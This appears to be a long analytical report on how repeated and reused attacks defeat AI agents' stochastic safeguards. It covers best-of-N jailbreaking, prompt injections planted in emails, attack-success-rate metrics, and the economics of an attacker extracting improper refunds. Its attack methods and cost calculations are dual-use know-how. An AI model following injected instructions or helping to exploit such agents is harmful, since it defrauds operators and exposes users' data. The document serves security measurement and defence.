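# Repeated Attacks on AI Agents: Query Budgets, Mass Exploitation and Lessons from Card Payments

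## Background: why AI defences fail by chance and how card payments are checked

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to act for people as well as talk to them, for example by issuing refunds, booking travel, or reading and sending email. Its operator sets rules on what it may do. The model applies many of those rules by judging each request as it arrives, and some of its judgements are wrong. Suppose an online shop's support agent wrongly grants one in 200 improper refund requests. If most customers are honest and the occasional dishonest one asks only once, the shop wrongly pays a few refunds a month and may never notice. But someone who runs a script that asks the same agent all day gets an improper refund about every 200 messages.

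Card companies have long dealt with repeated attacks like these. Criminals use software to guess card details by submitting many payments, and Visa (2024) estimates the resulting fraud losses at $1.1 billion a year.

### Why a refusal is a matter of chance

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step the model computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the software draws one. A setting called temperature controls this draw. At zero the software always takes the most likely token, and at higher settings it picks less likely tokens more often. The draw starts from a number called the random seed, so a new seed can produce a new answer to the same question. The model generates refusals in the same way. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) explain in *The Great Pretender* that a model at high temperature occasionally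 produces answers that it would suppress at a lower one.

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) put 876 harmful requests, none containing tricks, to four small open models, 20 times each, across four temperatures and five seeds. Another model labelled every answer as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests got answers with different labels. Even at temperature zero the figure was 5% to 12%, which Larsen attributes to rounding differences in the hardware and noise in the labelling. Instability was concentrated in requests that were borderline under policy. On one model, 89% of the copyright-related requests were unstable, while none of the 15 about self-harm were. Larger commercial models may well be more consistent, but many of the requests a support agent handles are borderline, such as a return two days late or a damaged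 parcel with no photograph.

Asking again can therefore work. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 unaltered harmful requests to Llama 2, an older open model. None succeeded when sent once, but half succeeded at least once when sent 100 times, as judged by the strictest of three automated evaluators. They hypothesise that safety training makes harmful answers less likely ("probabilistic suppression") but does not reliably prevent them.

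An attacker can also vary the wording of a message instead of relying on the seed. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) observes that small changes in wording can shift a model's behaviour greatly and unpredictably. Even with the temperature set to zero, when the same message nearly always gets the same answer, a reworded message may get a different one. A stochastic defence is one that can give different outcomes on repeated or slightly varied attempts, and so fails with some probability.

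Many operators add a classifier, a separate model that reads incoming messages or outgoing answers and blocks those that it scores as harmful. Classifiers sometimes block harmless messages and sometimes miss harmful ones. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the screening that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, built against questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The final system refuses 0.05% of production traffic, or 500 exchanges in every million, and presumably many of those are harmless. Testers sent 226,000 queries to an intermediate design and found two attacks that each drew detailed answers to more than five of the eight target questions. The screen is very good but still makes errors, and if its operator tightens it by blocking at a lower score, it will refuse more legitimate users.

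Combining defences helps, but by an uncertain amount. Two layers that each fail once in 200 would together fail once in 40,000 if their failures were unrelated. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, warns in its taxonomy of attacks that detection systems may have "correlated failures" with the models they watch. If so, a message that fools one layer is more likely than other messages to fool the second.

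### Who makes the attempts

Researchers divide attacks on agents into jailbreaks and prompt injections, but they disagree about which attacks belong in each category. *SoK* (2026), a survey of prompt injection, defines a jailbreak by its goal of extracting content the model was trained to refuse. It defines prompt injection by its mechanism, in which an attacker's text overrides an application's instructions. Under these definitions, forcing a support bot to recommend a competitor is an injection. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) likewise uses "direct prompt injection" for a user's message that conflicts with the operator's rules.

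For repeated attacks, it matters more who sends the attempts and what that person sees afterwards. On this view, a jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to refuse, such as a customer's request for an improper refund. A prompt injection is a set of instructions planted in material that an agent reads, which the agent then follows against its user's interest. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) draws nearly the same distinction. It describes the jailbreaker as typically the user, who directly controls the model's input, and an indirect injection as sitting in web pages, emails or documents that the agent fetches.

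In an example of prompt injection from Anthropic, a user asks an agent to read recent emails and draft replies to meeting requests. One email, apparently from a vendor, contains hidden instructions to forward confidential messages to an outside address, and the agent may follow them while the user waits for the drafts. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that a language model has no built-in boundary between instructions and data. The model predicts the next token from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. Database software can keep commands and data apart, which is how developers brought SQL injection, an older and similar-looking attack on websites, under control. David C doubts that prompt injection will ever be fully controlled in the same way and advises organisations to treat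 it as a residual risk.

The two kinds of attacker also learn at different speeds. A jailbreaker sees the agent's answer within seconds and can try again. Someone who plants an injection must wait for an agent to read it, and may learn the outcome only from a visible effect, such as whether a forwarded email arrives. They can avoid this delay by practising on their own account with the same agent. David C expects attackers to need to refine their attacks in this way, and suggests that operators watch for failed tool calls (the agent's requests to other programs) as an early sign of it.

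### Retrying and reuse

An attacker can turn a small failure rate into mass compromise by retrying or by reuse. Retrying means attacking one target repeatedly until an attempt succeeds, as the refund script does. Reuse means sending one working attack to many targets.

NIST names two properties that let attackers reuse an attack. A universal attack works on a range of separate queries, and a transferable attack works on models other than the one where the attacker found it. Cunningham and colleagues use "universal jailbreak" for a strategy that consistently gets past the safeguards on a majority of target queries in some domain. Developers build many applications on a small number of general-purpose models, so a weakness in one model can affect all of the products built on it.

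Attackers can reuse an attack even if it works only some of the time. Monteuuis and colleagues complain that some jailbreaks they found worked on only five of ten repeats. At that rate, an attacker who tried a jailbreak once on each of 10,000 shops running the same agent would get into about 5,000 of them. An injection that works only once in 200 attempts would succeed about 500 times if sent once to each of 100,000 inboxes that agents read.

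Retrying and reuse leave different traces. The refund script leaves about 199 failures in one shop's logs for every success, so the shop can notice the attack and has reason to cap attempts. The mass mailing leaves only one entry in each of 100,000 logs and never reaches a cap on attempts per target. An attacker can also combine the two by retrying where failures are unlikely to be noticed until an attack works, then reusing it on other targets.

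### What an attack success rate counts

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack attempts, or of attacked targets, on which the defence fails, and a figure means little unless the reader knows which was counted. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the name suggests a share of attacks, but published figures usually give the share of goals, meaning harmful requests in a test set, for which the attacker got an answer. The figure therefore depends heavily on how many tries the attacker had at each goal. They criticise one comparison of jailbreak methods in which the higher-scoring method had 392 tries at each request and the lower-scoring method was judged on a single answer.

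ASR@k makes the number of tries explicit. It is the share of targets or test scenarios that the attacker breaks at least once within k attempts. Take n targets, and let s_ij equal 1 if attempt j on target i succeeds and 0 if it fails. Then

ASR@k = (1/n) × Σ_i max(s_i1, s_i2, …, s_ik),

which is in substance the definition in *SEMA-Auto* (2026), a paper on automated jailbreaks. Suppose that a tester attacks 100 agents ten times each and succeeds on 20 of the 1,000 attempts. The ASR per attempt is 2%. If the successes fall on 20 different agents, ASR@10 is 20%. If two agents gave way every time and the other 98 never did, ASR@10 is 2%. The per-attempt rate is identical in the two cases, and the danger to a typical agent is very different.

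Anthropic's November 2025 results for its browser agent are easy to misread. The test attacker had 100 attempts in each environment, but Anthropic calculated the success rate as a share of attacks, so the best figure, 1.4%, is not the share of environments breached at least once. Anthropic wrote that a 1% rate "still represents meaningful risk". According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, the later model Opus 5 brought the browser rate to zero across 129 scenarios, though attacks in a more general test still succeeded at a rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts.

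How large a k deserves attention depends on the attacker's query budget, which is the number of attempts the attacker can make before running out of money, time or accounts or being detected, and on how well the attacker uses those attempts. An adaptive attacker learns from each failure, so odds of one in 200 may improve with later attempts. Nasr and colleagues describe the usual procedure as a loop in which the attacker proposes candidates, scores the responses, keeps the promising ones and revises. They give their attackers large computing resources because they want to know whether a defence can be broken at all, not how much effort it takes. That is a reasonable convention in security research, but a shop with a refund agent has good reason to care about the effort required, since it can influence it. NIST lists a cap on users' total queries as a possible mitigation and notes that such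 restrictions can get in the way of good uses.

### How an online card payment works

Card networks have treated the attacker's budget as something to control for years. An online payment involves five parties and takes a few seconds:

1. The cardholder types the card number, expiry date and security code, and often a billing address, into the website of the merchant.
2. The merchant sends these details to its own bank, the acquirer.
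3. The acquirer passes the request through the card network, for example Visa's, to the issuer, which is the cardholder's bank.
4. The issuer checks the details and the state of the account, then approves or declines. Its answer travels back along the same path to the merchant, whose website tells the shopper.

A merchant can also check whether a card is valid without charging it. Visa's *Anti-Enumeration and Account Testing Best Practices for Merchants* (2023) describes these account verification requests, which carry an amount of zero and follow the same route to the issuer.

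Enumeration, or card testing, means submitting many card payments automatically to find out which card details are valid. Attackers can do this because they see the same approval or decline as an honest shopper. According to Finextra, an approval confirms that the attacker has "legitimate payment account details", which can then be spent or sold. Visa's *Preventing Brute-Force Authorization Attacks* (2017) describes attackers who keep running numbers through merchants' websites until one is approved. Issuers declined 90% of such guesses in 2016, which implies that about one in ten was approved. Such a high rate makes more sense if the attackers already had some card data, and the PCI Security Standards Council, which sets the industry's data security rules, assumes that they begin with a very large stock of card numbers.

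A refusal can also help an attacker. The 2017 bulletin lists decline messages that identify the incorrect field, such as "Invalid CVV2" (the security code) and "Invalid Expiration Date". If the website passes the message on, the guesser knows what to change. A support agent that explains which refund rule a request breaks reveals the same kind of information. The comparison is imperfect because a wrong security code fails every time, while an agent may grant a request on the fortieth attempt after refusing it 39 times.

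Card companies counter guessing partly with velocity limits, which cap the number of attempts allowed in a given time with the same card, account, device or other identifier. In 2017, Visa suggested that issuers tighten their checks when a card reaches a suspicious number of attempts in 24 hours, and that merchants introduce a test for bots after, for example, five authorisations from one internet address or card. An attacker who changes the identifier that a limit tracks restarts its count.

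Anomaly detection is a broader check that flags activity that is unusual for a user, merchant or system. Visa tells merchants to investigate sudden spikes in declined payments, many approvals or declines on cards from a similar number range, and shoppers whose browser language does not match their location. None of these signs proves an attack. For example, a traveller shopping on a hotel computer may well trigger the last one.

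When a control blocks or flags such a person, the result is a false positive, meaning a legitimate request or user is wrongly treated as an attack. Because genuine payments far outnumber guesses, even a small error rate produces many false positives. Suppose one payment in 1,000 is a guess, and a rule blocks every guess but also blocks 1% of genuine payments. The rule then blocks about ten genuine payments for each guess.

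## The arithmetic of cheap retries

A shop that knows how often its support agent wrongly grants a refund can estimate what each improper refund would cost an attacker, and therefore whether the attack would be profitable. The estimate is simple if every attempt has the same chance of success, but it needs more care if some targets are harder than others or if the shop closes the attacker's accounts.

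### Repeated attempts on one target

Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p, and that the result of one attempt has no effect on the next. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k.

| Success rate per attempt (p) | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
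|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |

If a developer cuts the error rate to a tenth, the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success. This helps a lot against an attacker typing by hand but only a little against one using a script.

The average number of attempts per success, E, is 1/p. The attacker always makes one attempt and, if it fails, which happens with probability 1 − p, starts over. So E = 1 + (1 − p)E, which gives E = 1/p. If an attempt costs c, a success costs c/p on average. At two cents an attempt, the average cost per success is $2, $20 and $200 for the three rows of the table.

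*TRACE* (2026), a paper on jailbreaks that unfold over several messages, uses the same measure, dividing the average budget used per request by the attack success rate. It then compares defences by how much they raise this figure above that for an unprotected model. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) points out that a plain success rate counts an attack that works on the first query the same as one that uses the whole budget. Measuring the budget per success can therefore change which attack looks best. The method in *ATTCK-R* (2026) succeeded more often than its rivals but used the most tokens per success, because each conversation took about 53,200 tokens.

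The formula applies only to attempts that could turn out differently. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Depth, Not Breadth* that 100 tries of one attack were little more than a single try repeated, because every try used the same message, the same random seed and a temperature of zero. They raised the temperature and reran the whole experiment.

### When some targets are harder than others

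One shop's agent may grant one in 50 improper requests, while another shop's may grant one in 5,000. Putting the average of these two rates into the formula gives the wrong answer, sometimes by a large margin.

Zhang and colleagues made 100 attempts at each of 100 harmful requests on Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, under two different defences. The first had the model check each request before answering, and stopped 99.8% of attempts. The second used a separate classifier, and stopped 95.6%. If all requests had been equally hard, the formula would predict that about 18 requests would get through at least once under the first defence and 99 under the second. The actual numbers were 12 and 10. The classifier failed more often, but mostly on the same few requests. In a related test on another model, with one fixed wording per request, the classifier let 10 requests through all 100 times, blocked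 86 every time and gave mixed results on four.

When targets differ in p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, the share still unbroken after k attempts is the average of (1 − p)^k over all of them. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) showed that this average can shrink as a power of k, far more slowly than the exponential decline in each target's chance of surviving. This happens when enough targets have a p close to zero, because the easy targets fall first and leave the hard ones behind.

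A convenient way to describe such a population is the Beta distribution, which spreads p between 0 and 1 in proportion to p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1). The average p is α/(α + β), and a small α means that many targets are close to unbreakable. Multiplying by (1 − p)^k only adds k to the second exponent, so the average has an exact form:

ASR@k = 1 − B(α, β + k)/B(α, β).

B is the beta function, the area under the curve p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1) between 0 and 1. For large k, the unbroken share is roughly a constant times k^(−α), so making ten times as many attempts divides it by about 10^α.

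If α = 0.5 and β = 49.5, the average p is 1%. After 100 attempts on each target, 57% are still unbroken, compared with 37% if every target had a p of exactly 1%. After 1,000 attempts, 22% are still unbroken, compared with fewer than one in 20,000 if every p were equal. After 10,000 attempts, 7% of the unequal targets are still unbroken.

Each failure is also evidence that the target is hard to break. After k failures on one target, the expected chance that the next attempt works is α/(α + β + k), which in this example drops from 1% to 0.33% after 100 failures. An attacker who does not care which shop the money comes from does better to switch targets. Breaking every target costs much more, and if α is 1 or less, the expected cost per target, c times the average of 1/p, is infinite. The simple estimate of c/p, with the average p, is right for an attacker who spreads attempts across many targets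 but far too low for one who needs a particular target that happens to be hard.

### Forecasting 1,000 attempts from 100

Testing an agent 1,000 times on every scenario is expensive, so a developer would like to predict the result from fewer attempts. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the Beta model for this. "Best-of-N" means the attacker makes N separate attempts and needs only one to work.

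Their method starts by making n attempts at each harmful request and counting the successes. It then finds the α and β that make those counts most likely. Finally it takes the success rate measured at n attempts and extends it along the power law:

predicted ASR@N = 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α.

The Beta fit treats 100 failed attempts at a request as evidence that its p is low, but not zero. If each request's observed success rate were instead put into the retry formula as its true p, that request would get a p of zero, and the formula would predict that no number of retries could succeed.

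Feng and colleagues tested the method on 159 harmful requests with three attack methods, two models (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 8B) and two automated judges, giving 12 combinations. For each combination, they made 10,000 attempts per request, drew 100 of these at random, and used them to forecast the success rate at 1,000 attempts. The forecasts were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for the obvious alternative. The largest error was about six points, where the forecast was 82.5% and the true figure was 88.6%. Nine of the 12 forecasts were too low, so they understated the risk.

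The fitted α ranged from 0.15 to 1.44 and was below 1 in ten of the 12 combinations. Making ten times as many attempts cut the unbroken share by a factor of only 1.4 at the lowest α and about 28 at the highest. The ranking of attacks can therefore change as the query budget grows. A model trained to write jailbreak text did better than random changes to letters and capitals on the first attempt against GPT-4.1-mini, but the random changes had overtaken it by the fifteenth.

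The method can also work in reverse, to estimate how many attempts an attacker needs to break 95% of requests. Based on data from 200 attempts per request, the three reported estimates were 466, 382 and 197, while the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223. Errors of this size hardly matter when deciding where to cap attempts.

The evidence for the Beta distribution is weaker than the evidence for the forecasts. The distribution passed a statistical test of fit in nine of the 12 combinations, but it fit less well for Zhang and colleagues. They fitted a version that allows for some unbreakable requests to data from one of their own attacks. It gave a success rate of 55.3% at 100 attempts, where they had measured 67.0%. They attribute the gap to a mixture of requests that broke almost every time and others that broke rarely, and they declined to forecast beyond 100 attempts.

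Biroli (2026) argues in *Escaping Alignment* that the exponent is not fixed. In attacks of up to 10,000 attempts on small open models, the exponent kept rising, so the unbroken share fell increasingly faster than a power law predicts. Biroli's model, fitted on at most 100 variations of each request, misjudged the unbroken share at larger budgets by a factor of about 1.2, while the Beta model was off by factors of 1.7 and 1.9 on the two target models compared. A rising exponent may also explain why Feng and colleagues' forecasts tended to be too low. Neither approach covers adaptive attackers.

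None of these fits can show whether some targets are unbreakable. Feng and colleagues show that if a share π of targets has a p of zero, the success rate levels off at 1 − π instead of rising to 100%. But a target with a p of one in 10,000 survives 100 attempts 99% of the time, so it is hard to tell from an unbreakable one in a short test.

The judge's errors also add up over retries. If an automated judge wrongly marks one harmless answer in 1,000 as a successful attack, it will report 63% of unbreakable targets as broken after 1,000 attempts on each. When people checked a sample of answers for Biroli, they agreed with only 14% of the main judge's reports of harm, but with 79% of those from a stricter judge. The comparison with the Beta model came out the same way under the stricter judge. Monteuuis and colleagues found that success rates were 12 to 24 points higher when they relied on a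 single verdict than when they required ten harmful verdicts in a row. A shop can check for improper refunds more easily because it has payment records.

### The refund agent, with and without detection

The refund agent from the earlier example has an error rate of 0.5%. Suppose each attempt costs the attacker $0.02 and a refund is worth $80. The $0.02 is realistic, since *AMT-X* (2026) measured a cost of $0.020 per automated attack conversation for the attacker's model. The model under attack cost another $0.046, but here the shop pays for its own agent.

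An improper refund then costs the attacker $0.02/0.005 = $4 on average. With a budget of $12, enough for 600 attempts, the attacker has a 95% chance of getting at least one. At the prices in *AMT-X*, the shop would spend about $9 running its agent for every 200 attempts, more than twice what the attacker spends.

Now let the shop watch for suspicious requests. After each failed attempt it closes the account with probability q, and the attacker must buy a new one at price a. There are on average (1 − p)/p failures before each success, so the attacker loses (1 − p)q/p accounts along the way. The success uses up one more, assuming that the attacker abandons an account once it has received an improper refund. Adding the two and multiplying by the price gives

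cost per success = c/p + a(p + (1 − p)q)/p.

If q is 10%, the attacker uses up about 21 accounts per refund. The attack becomes unprofitable when an account costs more than about $3.64, because the accounts then cost more than the remaining $76 of profit.

| Chance of losing the account after a failure (q) | Accounts used per refund | Account price above which the attack loses money |
|---|---|---|
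| 1% | 3.0 | $25.42 |
| 10% | 20.9 | $3.64 |
| 50% | 100.5 | $0.76 |
| 100% | 200 | $0.38 |

The last row shows that even if a shop closed the account after every failure, an attacker who could get accounts for less than 38 cents each would still make money.

Some accounts are that cheap. *Identity Amortization* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026) cites average phone verification prices in 2024–25 of $0.26 for a US number and $0.10 for a British one. If a verified account costs $0.26 and q is 10%, each refund costs the attacker about $9.40. If q is 100%, each refund costs $56, which still leaves a profit of $24.

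The true price may be lower still, because one phone number can often verify several accounts. Maleki and colleagues calculate that assuming each account needs its own number overstates an attacker's costs by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3, based on prices from 2013–14, the most recent complete set they could find. In the formula, a becomes the price of a number divided by the accounts it supports, plus any separate cost per account. Limiting the number of accounts per phone number raises the price again without charging customers who have only one account.

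Accounts that real people supply seem to cost more. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026), a study of a marketplace where AI agents post paid tasks, found a median price of $13 per worker for tasks involving credential and account fraud, from only eight listings. At $13 an account, an improper refund would cost about $276, and nobody would bother. A refund agent can also require a past order. An account with one probably costs much more than a bare phone-verified account, but each shop would have to find out the price of its own accounts.

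Good figures for q are harder to find. *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* (2024) found that platforms had acted on only 19.7% of the fraudulent accounts it identified. Each account may have misbehaved many times, so the chance of losing an account after any one failure could be far lower. A shop can raise q by closing accounts more readily, but this produces more false positives. The formula also assumes that the shop cannot link a new account to the ones it has closed. If it can, the attacker also needs a new device or address, which raises a.

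A velocity limit works through the same term. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), a study of fake votes on a public ranking of language models, puts the cost of an attack that needs N actions at

⌈N/m⌉ × account price + N × cost per action + preparation cost,

where m is the number of actions allowed per account and the brackets mean rounding up. If the shop allows five refund requests per account and has no other detection, 200 attempts need 40 accounts, and the attack stops paying at about $1.90 per account. In this example, a strict cap does more than a detector that catches 10% of failures.

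### Learning, reuse and reversal

The calculations so far assume that p is fixed, that every success costs as much as the first, and that the attacker keeps all the money. These assumptions fail in real attacks, mostly in ways that help the attacker.

An adaptive attacker's p rises with practice. A larger budget leaves more room to recover from refusals, as *MT-JailBench* (2026) observes of jailbreaks that run over several messages. The formula must then give each attempt its own probability, and the chance of at least one success becomes

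1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_k).

Suppose the refund attacker starts at 0.5% but doubles the odds after every 50 failures. The first refund then takes about 94 attempts on average instead of 200 and costs $1.88, excluding accounts. With q at 10%, the account price needed to stop the attack rises from $3.64 to about $7.60. A shop that measured p by repeatedly sending the same set of test messages would set its defences too low. Defenders can also learn, and p falls if the operator spots the pattern and fixes the agent during the attack.

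Reuse changes the sums far more. Say that accounts cost $5, so that by the formula the attack should not pay. The first refund costs the attacker $4 plus 20.9 accounts, or $108.50, for a return of $80. But the attacker now has a message that works. If it works half the time, like some of the jailbreaks that Monteuuis, Chen and Petit repeated, the next refund costs only the same formula with 0.5 in place of p. That comes to $5.54, nearly all of it for accounts. The attacker is in profit by the second refund, and over 100 refunds the average cost is

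($108.50 + 99 × $5.54)/100 = $6.57.

More generally, if the first success costs C₁ and each later one costs C₂, the average over n successes is C₂ + (C₁ − C₂)/n, which approaches C₂ as n grows. *S1-Evo* (2026) does the same calculation for its own attack, dividing the tokens used in preparation by the number of targets. Preparation took 339,000 tokens across four test sets. Given the number of targets in those sets, the average was 1,091 tokens per target, including 687 for the attack itself. A shop that judges its safety by the cost of a first success is therefore relying on the attacker to stop there, or on being able to notice and fix the weakness within a refund or two.

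If the shop cancels a share v of improper refunds before the attacker can spend the money, each success is worth an average of (1 − v) × $80. Cancelling half of them lowers the account price that stops the attack from $3.64 to $1.72. Cancelling 95% leaves $4 per success, roughly the cost of the attempts, so the attack makes no profit even with free accounts. Reversal doesn't help when the attacker wants information, because the shop can't take back a customer's address once the agent has disclosed it.

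Because a reversal is possible, the attacker also has to get the money out quickly. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) describes fraudsters who need merchant accounts, bank cards or recruited helpers to receive the proceeds. Unlike fake customer accounts, these do not get cheaper in bulk. If each one costs h and can take n refunds before someone shuts it down, this adds h/n per success to the formula. The hurry produces bursts of transactions, which leave a visible pattern but give the platform little time to step in.

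## Laboratory tests of how attack success grows with attempts

The refund calculations depend on how often one attempt succeeds and how much that rate differs between targets. A shop can't calculate either figure, but researchers measure both by attacking models repeatedly and recording the share of targets broken after 1, 10, 100 or more attempts. The resulting curves rise at very different speeds, partly because the models differ and partly because the testers counted different things.

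### Best-of-N jailbreaking

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) ran the experiment that much of the later work builds on. They repeatedly sent a model 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, making small random changes to the text each time. They stopped trying each request when an automated judge reported a harmful answer or after 10,000 attempts, and checked the reported successes by hand.

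The requests almost never worked when sent once and unaltered, with success rates of 0.6% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0% on Gemini 1.5 Pro. After 100 altered attempts per request, the attack had succeeded on 41% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. After 10,000, it had succeeded on 78% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 89% for GPT-4o and 50% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. On GPT-4o, an attack limited to 100 attempts per request cost $9 and succeeded on half of the requests. The attack also worked on spoken requests, succeeding on between 59% and 87% of them, depending on the model, with up to 7,200 attempts.

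After 500 attempts, the altered requests had broken 3.5 to 22 times as many targets as unaltered requests sent equally often. When the researchers resent a message that had worked once, it produced a harmful answer only about 20% of the time. Many of the successes therefore depended on chance, and an attacker reusing such a message would need about five attempts per success.

Hughes and colleagues found that the success rate after N attempts roughly followed

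−log(ASR@N) = a × N^(−b),

with constants a and b fitted to each model. When most targets have fallen, −log(ASR) is nearly equal to the share still unbroken, so this is close to the power law described in the previous section. Curves fitted to the first 1,000 attempts predicted the result at 10,000 to within 4.4 percentage points on average for text, but the predictions were consistently too low for the models that broke most often.

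Later researchers have questioned the fit. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the attempts were not fully independent, because the attack ran in batches of 60 and stopped at the first success. Stopping there also meant that each request yielded at most one success, which gives little evidence of how hard that request is. Biroli disputes that the curve is a clean power law. Other researchers had reported that success starts to grow faster at very large budgets, which Biroli attributes to small test sets.

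Crude disguises have become much less effective since 2024. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tried six fixed disguises on each of 7,826 harmful requests. Only 0.17% of these attempts worked against Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.04% against Claude Fable 5. Franco tried each disguise once per request, not thousands of times as in the 2024 experiment, so the results are not directly comparable. An attacking program that rewrote its messages after each refusal succeeded far more often, on 8.5% of requests against Opus 4.8 and 5.0% against Fable 5. Much of the testing has also moved towards attackers that adapt and agents that can take actions.

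### Public competitions

In March and April 2025 Gray Swan, a company that runs attack competitions, offered $171,800 in prizes for making agents break their operators' rules. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 simulated deployments, either by messaging the agent or by planting instructions in material it read. About 62,000 attempts (3.4%) succeeded, and every model failed in every kind of scenario. Planted instructions worked in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for direct messages.

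The organisers then built a test called ART (Agent Red Teaming) from 4,700 of the successful attacks and replayed these against 19 models. One attack was enough to break between 20% and 60% of the scenarios, depending on the model. After ten attacks, the share was close to 100% for most models. These figures are much higher than 3.4%, but they aren't directly comparable because ART contains only attacks that had already worked on some model. It measures what an attacker can do by reusing proven attacks, more than by retrying from scratch.

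Gray Swan ran a second competition on prompt injection alone. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 271,588 attempts by 464 people on 13 models, with 8,648 successes in 41 scenarios. In 32 of the scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and gave the user no sign of it. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attackers could see the agent's whole conversation up to that point and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Real attackers seldom have this information.

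On every model, successful attacks increased roughly linearly with attempts, so the competitors as a group did not run out of attacks that worked. But they could switch between scenarios and models and reuse what had worked elsewhere, so this does not show that a single scenario stays equally easy to attack after many failures.

The success rate also depends on the denominator. Competitors could try an attack and see the agent's response before deciding whether to submit it for judging. They submitted 67,634 of their attempts, so the overall success rate is 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of those submitted.

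### System cards

A system card is a developer's published report on its tests of a new model. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, gives attack success rates on ART of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after 10 and 63.0% after 100. In the second competition, only 0.5% of attempts against the same model had succeeded. Much of the gap is probably due to the attacks, since ART's had all worked before, but the scenarios and the definition of success also differed.

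Attack success also depends on what the agent is operating. In Anthropic's card for Opus 4.6, from February 2026, no injection succeeded against the model as a coding agent. When the model operated a computer through the screen with extended thinking (written reasoning before it acts), 17.8% of single attempts succeeded. Within 200 attempts, the attacker succeeded in 78.6% of the scenarios, or 57.1% with additional safeguards.

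By the time of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, Claude models were scoring at or near the maximum on ART, and the company had dropped it. The replacement, also built with Gray Swan, contains 1,130 injections in 28 new scenarios. Opus 5 gave way to a single attempt 0.2% of the time, compared with 0.5% for Opus 4.8 and 3.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The differences after 15 attempts were large:

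| Model | Chance that the attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

An attacker with 15 attempts at Opus 5 is less likely to succeed than one with a single attempt at GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic ran the comparison, which is a reason for some caution, although the set-up did not obviously favour its models. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have had some. It warns that Gemini 3.1 Pro's result is not comparable because the attackers had practised on that model.

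From Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, the attack success rate after 15 attempts on the same test fell by almost two-thirds. The success rates against Anthropic's models of 63% in the older figures and 2% eight months later are not comparable, because the attacks, the scenarios and the number of attempts all changed.

### Testing the retry formula

If every target were equally hard, the success rate for one attempt would be enough to predict the rest of the curve. Several of these tests report both the rate per attempt and the share of scenarios broken at least once, so readers can check the prediction. All Opus 5 figures below are for the model with extended thinking and without additional safeguards.

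| Test | Attempts per scenario | ASR per attempt | Predicted share broken | Measured share broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, ART | 10 | 4.7% | 38% | 34% |
| Opus 4.5, ART | 100 | 4.7% | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, newer injection test | 15 | 3.1% | 38% | 20% |
| Opus 5, newer injection test | 15 | 0.2% | 3% | 2% |
| Opus 5, coding | 200 | 0.56% | 67% | 33% (13 of 40) |
| Opus 5, computer use | 200 | 0.54% | 66% | 7% (1 of 14) |
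| Opus 5, browser | 10 | 3.7% | 31% | 9% (11 of 129) |

The formula's prediction is too high every time, as expected if some targets are harder than others. A shop that knows only its agent's error rate per attempt can therefore treat the prediction as an upper limit, as long as attackers do not get better with practice.

The Opus 4.5 figures fit a simple model in which each attempt has a 7.5% chance of success in 63% of the scenarios and no chance in the other 37%. The average success rate would then be 4.7%. Applied only to the vulnerable scenarios, the formula would predict successful attacks in 34% of all scenarios after 10 attempts and 63% after 100, which matches what Anthropic measured. Three numbers cannot prove the model right, and the 37% may have been safe only from the attacks in ART. But the model explains how a curve can follow the formula closely for ten attempts and then fall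 far below it.

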